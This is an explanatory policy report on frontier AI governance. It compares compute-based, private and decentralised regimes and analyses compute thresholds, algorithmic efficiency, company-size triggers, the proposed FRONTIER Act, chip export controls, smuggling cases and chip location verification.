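# Combining compute-based, private and decentralised governance of frontier AI

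## The three models and the jobs a regime has to do

Frontier AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and technical controls that governments, companies and others use to keep the most capable AI systems from causing severe harm. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Few firms build these models, so regulators can track them more easily than AI in general, and dangerous new capabilities are likely to appear in them first, as Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

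Lawmakers cannot easily write "most capable" into a statute, so they often use training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Union's AI Act automatically treats a model as a systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, according to *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that is not yet law, would set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and count later rounds of training along with the original run. Training compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do.

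### Compute governance

In compute governance, governments use chips, data centres and cloud services to monitor, limit or set conditions on AI development. In October 2022, for example, the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for compute-based governance. It argues that chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to take back. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. A supplier can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer, and anyone with access can count the chips and the operations they perform. Very few companies can make them. Some steps in the supply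 chain have between one and three firms, as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence notes in its summary of the paper, while each product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Only about one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were the kind used for these training runs, so a government could control them and leave game consoles and small university clusters alone.

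Sastry and colleagues derived three powers for governments from these properties: to see who is developing what, to steer computing towards some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules by physical means, such as denying chips to an offender. They called this "one tool for AI governance" and acknowledged its weaknesses, including better algorithms, dangerous models that need little computing, and evasion.

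Parts of the paper are now out of date. When it appeared in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP, and its case for detection assumed that training happens in large, recognisable data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls that assumption "increasingly fragile" and warns that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade if methods for training across scattered sites keep scaling.

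### Private governance

In private governance, non-state bodies such as developers, industry groups, auditors and insurers write or check safety rules, with or without state backing. In its simplest form, a developer publishes a frontier safety framework (its own rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models) and pays an outside auditor to check whether it follows them.

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed a more demanding system in which a government first decides what outcome it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents. Private regulators devise ways to reach that outcome, and must show that their methods work to get a licence. Companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one. Competition is supposed to bring money and talent into regulation. Regulators do not compete on how well they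 protect the public, because every licence-holder has to meet the government's target.

This differs from self-regulation because the government chooses the target. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), a later version of the proposal, describes two deficits that it should repair. The first is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones as fast as the industry moves. The second is that industry bodies have the technical skill but answer to no voters, even though many choices about AI are choices about values. Clark worked at OpenAI when the original proposal came out and at Anthropic by the time of the journal version, so both versions have an author employed by a company that such a market would regulate. That is a reason to look closely at who would license the regulators, though it does not make the argument wrong.

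Ball's version is voluntary. Developers who opt in submit to a private body that the government has authorised, and in return they get protection from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse their models. Developers who don't opt in stay under ordinary law.

### Decentralised governance

Decentralised governance spreads rule-making and checking over many independent bodies, none of which can command the rest. For example, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI, and none of the three can overrule another. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

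The theory grew out of the study of city government. Mid-twentieth-century reformers wanted to merge the many overlapping local governments of an American metropolitan area into one. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) gave "Gargantua" as one name for this ideal of a single dominant centre, and questioned whether the overlap was as chaotic as it looked. Vincent Ostrom later gave the example of the FBI, which does not necessarily duplicate the work of a local police force. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, trace the broader concept from the philosopher Michael Polanyi to Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, and define it as many decision centres with limited, autonomous powers under an overarching set of rules. Regulators with no common rules would therefore not qualify.

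For the Ostroms' school, whether many centres work efficiently depends on three conditions, which Ostrom (1972) set out in *Polycentricity*: units of government should match the scale of the effects they deal with, cooperate where they have joint interests, and have some procedure for settling their conflicts. The first condition is hard to meet for frontier AI, since harm from a model trained in one state can spread to others.

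Others have since applied the argument to AI. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relies on the claim that central schemes fail when they suppress local practical knowledge. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) finds a more mixed record in the history of international regimes. Central bodies tend to be slow and brittle, but they concentrate political power where it can be useful and make it easier to take part. Forum shopping, in which a party picks whichever body suits it best, can be an argument for or against centralisation.

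### Dispersed authority and dispersed development

People also use "decentralised" to describe how AI is built. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse in policy debates. In distributed training, one operator trains a model across several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many independent parties contribute computers and no central entity coordinates them. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, from the startup Prime Intellect, one of several firms that have trained models of around 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Both arrangements depend on newer algorithms that reduce communication between sites, often by a factor of up to 500. When Kryś and colleagues wrote, no training system was fully decentralised, though some startups were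 aiming for that.

Authority over AI can be dispersed while development stays centralised, or the reverse. For example, the three American states regulate companies that each keep central control of their own training runs. The reverse would occur if a single national regulator had to oversee a model that thousands of volunteers had trained together.

The distinction matters because arguments for one kind of dispersal do not carry over to the other. Someone may want many regulators, so that no single agency can be too lenient or too powerful, without wanting a model that nobody can switch off. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised development is good. They say it reduces the concentration of power but warn that it could leave "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

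### Six jobs

CeSIA says a national regime needs ways to develop safety standards, let regulators see what developers are doing, and enforce compliance. When designing a regime, it helps to divide these further and to add the cases that escape the regime altogether.

1. Decide whom the rules cover. This can go wrong even when the developer is famous. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state's law did not reach a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed that law after vetoing a broader bill.
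2. Keep them covered. Developers can move, buy chips through intermediaries, or reorganise their training so that it no longer meets the legal description.
3. Set the safety standard. The EU's AI Act demands an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and somebody has to work out what is adequate for a model that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal.
4. Check it. Somebody has to test the models, read the internal records and compare both with the standard.
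5. Compel correction. Under the EU's Act, CeSIA notes, fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
6. Cope with models outside anyone's control. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and Ball points out that people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards, frequently with very little computing. An order to the original developer then changes nothing about the copies.

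Supporters of the three governance models claim different jobs for them.

| Job | Compute governance | Private governance | Decentralised governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whom the rules cover | Yes: a threshold in FLOP | Partly: developers opt in, or a law makes them buy oversight | Partly: each body draws its own line |
| Keep them covered | Yes: chip registries, reports from cloud firms | No | Partly: escape from one body is not escape from all |
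| Set the safety standard | No | Yes: specialists write detailed rules | Yes: several bodies try different rules |
| Check it | Partly: the size of a training run, not its safety | Yes: audits and tests | Yes: more than one checker |
| Compel correction | Yes: loss of access to chips | Partly: loss of a certificate or of legal protection | Yes: one body can act when another will not |
| Cope with models outside anyone's control | Partly: running a model at scale still takes many chips | No | Partly: local defence and recovery |

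Compute governance works best for finding developers and stopping them, but it offers almost nothing for defining what a safe AI model is. Private governance has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Decentralised governance is harder to compare with either because it concerns how many bodies hold a power, not which power they hold. For example, fifty agencies could split the job of checking and all do it badly. None of the three governance models offers much for the job in the last row of the table.

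### Capture, non-compliance and evasion

Regimes fail in different ways, and three of them need separate names because the remedies differ.

Capture occurs when a rule-maker or checker favours the interests of those it oversees, or of another powerful party. For example, an auditor might pass a weak safety plan because the developer supplies most of its income. Clark and Hadfield treat capture as a risk in their own design, and they look for lessons in the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX.

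Non-compliance occurs when a covered developer fails to do what the rules or its own promises require. For example, a company might promise to test every model before release and then skip the tests. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state's attorney general made an allegation of this kind in November 2026, suing OpenAI for misleading the public and for knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

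Evasion means arranging activities so that the rules do not apply or nobody can enforce them. A developer might split one training run into smaller jobs across several cloud providers, so that no provider sees a run large enough to report. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. They think newer training methods make it much more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

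Heavier fines discourage non-compliance but do little about a developer the rules no longer reach. Wider coverage helps against evasion but is worth little if the checker has an interest in overlooking violations. Some gaps involve none of these three problems. The gap Pho described in California's law existed because the state had chosen a narrow law, and OpenAI did not have to evade anything.

### Why real regimes mix the models

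The three governance models are ideal types, simplified so that real arrangements, which never quite match them, can be compared. Ostrom made the same point about his own categories in 1972, writing that a system with one dominant centre can contain elements of a many-centred one, and vice versa. Even the founding proposals mix the models, since Clark and Hadfield's private regulators need a government to license them, and Sastry and colleagues expected other tools to handle what compute governance cannot.

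The FRONTIER Act has elements of all three models. It uses training compute to identify frontier models. Large developers would write and publish their own safety frameworks, and the largest would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private body that assesses whether a developer meets safety goals. State attorneys general who opt in to receive reports could enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day alongside the federal Attorney General, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Six House members from both parties sponsored the bill, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was introduced and referred to two committees on 23 July 2026.

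## Deciding which developers are covered

A law on frontier AI must specify who has to obey it, and lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold, which covers any developer that trains a model with more than a fixed number of FLOP. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, used the same number.

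Developers have to plan large training runs in advance, so they can estimate the compute a run will use before it starts, and regulators can impose duties before a dangerous model exists. A compute threshold also spares startups and university groups, which cannot afford runs of that size. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that reliance on ever larger runs made AI progress fairly predictable, because researchers could roughly forecast a model's performance from the compute and data used to train it. Regulators could therefore watch a few large companies and prepare for what came next.

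Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research has shown models above 10^26 FLOP to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended the threshold as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4. Laws often use rough proxies, so imprecision alone is not a reason to reject the threshold. Its value depends on how closely training compute tracks danger, and for how long.

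### Estimating training compute

A model's first and usually largest phase of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. A rule of thumb gives the computing this takes:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. N includes only active parameters because many large models use just part of their network for each token.

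For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 4% below a 10^26 threshold. If the developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well, and this adds 5%, the total rises to about 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold. Whether the law covers this model depends on whether it counts later training, as the FRONTIER Act does.

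Five percent is a modest assumption. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited industry observers who estimated that everything after pretraining uses 10 to 20% of a model's training compute, and many expected the share to grow. At 20%, the training compute for the model in the example would total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Even if later training counts, other accounting questions remain. Companies train models on text that other models generated, and a law has to specify whether the computing that produced the text counts too. When a training run fails and restarts from a saved checkpoint, the lost work might or might not count. If a model keeps learning after release, running it also trains it, so that computing might count as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer these questions, but they expect different states to answer them differently. The same model might then be covered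 in one state and not in another, even though both set the threshold at 10^26. A developer 4% below the threshold would also have a strong incentive to choose whichever counting method kept it below.

Outsiders can rarely check whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, because developers often keep their training compute private. Any count of the models above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP therefore relies partly on estimates. Caputo wrote in January 2025 that GPT-4 and similar models already qualified for the EU's special obligations. Six months later, Ball and Ramakrishnan said it was not known whether OpenAI's o1 or o3 had crossed 10^26 FLOP. Companies are easier to count than models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms building frontier systems at five to ten.

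### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C₀ today will take C₀/r^t after t years. If r is 3, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. A newcomer could then build a model as capable as the ones the law was written for while staying far below the law's compute threshold.

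A threefold yearly improvement is probably too low an estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares the published estimates and gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP after a year at the twofold rate, 10^25 at the tenfold rate and 2 × 10^24 at the fiftyfold rate.

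| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end) | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold (illustration) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (best guess) | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50-fold (high end) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The range is wide because the evidence is thin. Most estimates compare public models whose training compute is a guess, and a few unusual pairs can distort the results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute, which would imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of more than 200 million a year. A more plausible comparison is between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute. The newer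 model does much better on a standard test of knowledge, and Epoch AI estimates from such results that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to five a year.

Some estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the most efficient model yet to reach each level of ability and finds that the training compute required falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This catch-up rate arguably matters most for a compute threshold, because the threshold fails when somebody can stay below it and still reproduce an ability already known to be dangerous.

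But small developers may benefit less. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If gains keep growing with scale, much of the measured progress benefits mainly companies that already train on enormous machines. Better training data probably explains much of the rest, which small developers can more easily buy or copy. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so they are weak evidence about runs a hundred million times larger.

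The newest data are on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, found that the loss (strictly, log-perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

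This does not mean that thresholds now age seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more computing, and only better use of computing makes a compute threshold obsolete. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), suggests that the bend appeared because OpenAI solved a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of computing. The researcher Toby Ord worried that the bend might be a measurement artefact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

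All of the figures also come from one company, so they do not justify replacing the tenfold estimate, but they do suggest that a regulator should not wait long between reviews. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years. If the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, it would fall a hundredfold in two years.

### Ability that training compute does not measure

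A model can also become more capable without extra training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, work through a problem at length before answering, and they do better on many tasks when given more computing time. This extra computing time does not change the total in the training record.

OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, in the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, even though it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Similarly, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration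 in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models.

Running a model also keeps getting cheaper. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) calculates that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. A dangerous use that is too expensive for most people when a model comes out may be affordable a year later, even if no one has done a new training run that would bring them under the law.

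Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, widens the gap further because the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and needed 3% of its training compute. At that ratio, a copy of a 10^26 FLOP model would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below even the EU's threshold. Developers usually leave the large model's training compute out of the small model's total. A law could count the compute for both together if the same company made them, but that is much harder if an outsider made the copy by collecting answers from somebody else's model.

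A very large training run is still good evidence that a model deserves attention, though a smaller run is little reason to rule a model out. In early 2025, Caputo suspected that pretraining was running out of useful data and that compute thresholds would therefore lose their meaning. That looked right for a while, since Don't Worry About the Vase sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. But OpenAI's base models have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

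### Spending and revenue

The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan and Ball, who wrote the voluntary scheme for private oversight described earlier, propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American law already regulates many financial firms at the company level, with duties that depend on their size. It regulates medicines one product at a time, but that works because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory, while an AI company changes its products constantly.

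A spending threshold has several advantages. Regulators can track a company's budget more easily than its training methods, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. Nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The law can also cover dangers that no single model creates, such as the theft of a secret training method, an employee who sabotages a safety system, or hundreds of small models working together.

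The obvious way to avoid the threshold is to divide spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that courts and regulators have long known how to treat companies under common control as one, and that this would be easy to spot because there are so few frontier firms. The FRONTIER Act likewise includes a developer's affiliates in its total.

They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies that spend far less than $1 billion. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for those models. Low salaries or subsidised computing could also keep a capable developer below a spending threshold.

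Revenue is a worse test on its own because a laboratory with billions from investors but no product has no revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would count a developer as "large" only if it has both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A rich laboratory with no product would therefore avoid the duties of large developers.

### Tested capabilities

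If the worry is that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, the most direct approach is to test models for that ability and regulate those that have it. The regulation then applies whether the ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation from another model.

Capability tests are a bad sole trigger for regulation because somebody has to run them before the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that much of the value of regulation lies in finding this out. Dangerous properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Worse, a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring it under the law. Capability tests work better as a second step, once a developer already has a duty to test. The results can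 then determine how strict its other duties should be.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wants developers to compare models by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, and to use it in shared safety standards. This measure falls between a compute count and a capability test. Unlike a FLOP count, it would show when a model had learned more from the same amount of compute. But it doesn't reflect later training, and Don't Worry About the Vase warns that scores from different companies are hard to compare because they depend on the training data and on how each company splits text into tokens. Lorica reports Anthropic's related concern that limits on pretraining would encourage laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A coverage threshold based only on pretraining loss would create a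 similar incentive.

### Number of users

A widely used AI system can do great damage even if its capabilities are unexceptional. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on. If an attacker found a way to manipulate it, systems across the economy could fail at the same time. A threshold based on the number of users would cover such a system, and companies that charge for access already know roughly how many customers they have.

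For most other frontier risks, the number of users is a poor guide. A company can use its most capable model internally for months before release, when it has no customers. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, however many users the model has. The developer of an open-weight model cannot count the people who run it on their own computers. User numbers make more sense as an extra test for reliability and security duties, alongside some other test for catastrophic risk.

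### Designation by an authority

A legislature can also let an official or agency name the models they consider dangerous. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can decide that a model has "high impact capabilities", while the 10^25 FLOP line only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can therefore respond without waiting for a new law if, for example, a cheap model turns out to be unusually good at hacking.

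But the agency first has to find out about the model. Caputo argues that the system implicitly depends on a small group of well-known companies, and that designation will become difficult if many more companies reach the frontier. The compute threshold will probably matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives an overstretched agency a definite cutoff. Designation also gives a few officials a lot of power. They could exempt a favoured company or target an unpopular one, and developers would find it hard to predict whether the rules will apply to them. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would limit abuse but slow decisions somewhat.

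### Thresholds that can only rise

Legislators know that the thresholds they set will go out of date, so they often let a regulator change them. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them.

This seems inconsistent with the bill's own instructions, which tell the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking account of advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 could do what worried Congress in a 10^26 FLOP model in 2026, the Under Secretary would have to take that advance into account, but only Congress could lower the threshold.

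A power to raise thresholds but not lower them is right when the main problem is excessive coverage. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 FLOP, and many of their models may be harmless by then. Such a power also suits dangers that depend on being ahead of everyone else. A model that can break into most computer systems today may be little threat in three years if defenders have used better models to fix the weaknesses it exploits. Inflation is a good reason to raise the dollar thresholds, since otherwise the law would gradually cover smaller firms. There is also a constitutional argument that elected legislators should decide whether to extend a law to people it did not originally cover.

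Raising the compute threshold over time is wrong when the danger comes from a fixed ability. Instructions for making a pathogen do not become safer because a newer model can do something more impressive. If the compute needed to train a model that can give those instructions falls each year, the threshold has to fall too, and raising it widens the gap between the two. Defining the threshold as a fraction of the largest known training run would keep the number of covered models fairly steady, but it would not solve this problem, because the threshold would still rise as the frontier advanced.

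A regulator that faces both situations needs to be able to raise and lower the threshold. Lowering it could require more evidence than raising it, such as published test results showing that models below the current threshold can cause catastrophic harm. The bill already delays any change for at least 180 days, which would give newly covered developers some time to prepare.

### Compute and company size together

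The main argument for using both a compute threshold and a company-size threshold is that they fail for different reasons. If better training methods take a company's models below the FLOP threshold, the size threshold can still cover it because it still has a large payroll. The compute threshold can cover a company that hides its spending through creative accounting, since a large training run still needs thousands of chips. It can also cover a newcomer that may start a huge run before its annual accounts show how much it spends.

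How a law combines the two thresholds matters as much as where it sets them. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a law could cover only developers that cross both thresholds, or any developer that crosses either one.

| Developer and model | Must cross both lines | Either line is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rich company, very large run | Covered | Covered |
| Rich company, efficient models below the compute line | Not covered | Covered |
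| Small company, very large run on cheap future chips | Not covered | Covered |
| Small company, distilled model below the compute line | Not covered | Not covered |

Requiring developers to meet both a compute threshold and a size threshold protects small developers. Amendments to SB 1047 added a similar condition, at least $100 million in training costs, after critics warned that cheaper computing would bring more and more models under the bill. The FRONTIER Act also requires both for its main duties, since a developer has to pass the compute threshold before its size matters. The drawback is that the law does not cover a rich company whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP. Few leading companies are likely to be in that position today, but better training methods will make it easier to stay below the threshold, and the bill would not let the Under Secretary lower it in response.

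For light duties, such as telling the regulator about a training run or publishing a safety framework, meeting either the compute threshold or the company-size threshold should be enough. Covering a harmless developer by mistake burdens it little, and the reports would help show whether the compute threshold still identifies the dangerous models. Expensive duties, such as outside audits, are better tied to company size, because a company that spends billions on AI can afford an audit even if its models took little compute to train. A narrow definition of AI spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted for general-purpose AI, would exclude a bank that spends heavily on fraud-detection software.

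Neither rule covers the small company with a distilled model. An authority with the power to designate developers could bring the company under the law, provided that somebody tests the model and reports the results to the authority, ideally before the company publishes the weights.

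## Tracking chips and computing so that coverage holds

A compute threshold covers a developer only if somebody can tell that the developer has crossed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 ways to track or control chips, found that the EU, the UK and the United States under Biden's executive order all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to check them.

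Sastry and colleagues argued that computing power makes a check possible because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it and inspectors can count it. In mid-2025 the largest training runs drew well over 100 megawatts, which Kryś and colleagues compare to the electricity use of about 80,000 households.

Control also depends on the small number of companies that make the chips. As of 2023, only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States could make the most advanced processors, and fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make even the previous generation. Chipmakers depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the finest circuits. A chip passes from the factory to an exporter, a data centre and often a cloud customer, and governments can intervene at each step.

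### Export controls

An export control makes it illegal to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers without a licence. Governments already use export controls more than any other hardware control, and apply them to chipmaking machines as well as chips.

American policy on exporting chips to China has changed direction several times since the first controls of October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump said the United States would allow shipments of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision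 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on licences for these shipments from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

The law firm Pillsbury lists several conditions that exporters must meet under the January rule. A laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States. Chips made abroad would presumably also incur a 25% tariff when they entered the country for testing, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A rule like this slows a rival down but still lets it obtain frontier-scale computing.

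The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its export controls again on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Bureau also threatens penalties, such as import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

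Export controls reduce chipmakers' sales and give the target country a reason to make its own chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire for this reason, while lenient ones let evasion continue. Experts disagree about how close China is to self-sufficiency. Some say its manufacturing is generations behind, while others say its newest chips are approaching recent Western designs.

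### Evidence of smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the testimony as Huang's first acknowledgement that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China.

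Huang did not say how many. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers that number the most important thing the hearings could have established. The available figures describe single cases. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik based on NBC's reporting. A court may reject these charges.

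If all the money in that case had bought chips like Nvidia's H100, at roughly $40,000 each including a share of the server, it would have bought 62,500 chips. Working together at 40% of their peak speed, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about seven weeks. The real shipments may have contained different hardware and gone to many buyers, but a few cases like this could supply a frontier developer.

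Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In October 2023 the United States blocked chip sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Three weeks later, McGuire writes, Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singaporean entity, and Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider within four days. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. The sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. Huang said Nvidia did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

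Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible supplier was the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker. Companies can still sell to that affiliate without a licence because the controls do not cover Chinese firms inside the United States. The new licence requirement for Singapore deals with the original gap but not this one.

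An older assessment quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* called chip diversion "relatively small and insignificant". That view is harder to defend now that single cases involve billions of dollars. Such cases also show the limits of checks at the point of sale, since the seller may not know who really owns the buyer or where the chips will go next.

### Registries and location checks

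A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owners from manufacture to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. An unexplained gap in the record would give investigators a lead. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a registry needs engineering work but no basic research. Analysts can already use customs data to find countries that serve as intermediaries for restricted chips.

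Owners can lie to a registry, so regulators also need to check where the chips are. In the method that the taxonomy considers most practical, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ ct/2

A chip's distance from a server is at most the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres per second) multiplied by half the round-trip time. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. The method would fail if somebody copied the secret key out of the chip, so its security depends on the hardware as well as on physics.

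The taxonomy cites estimates that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could support it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm this. It sells a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in.

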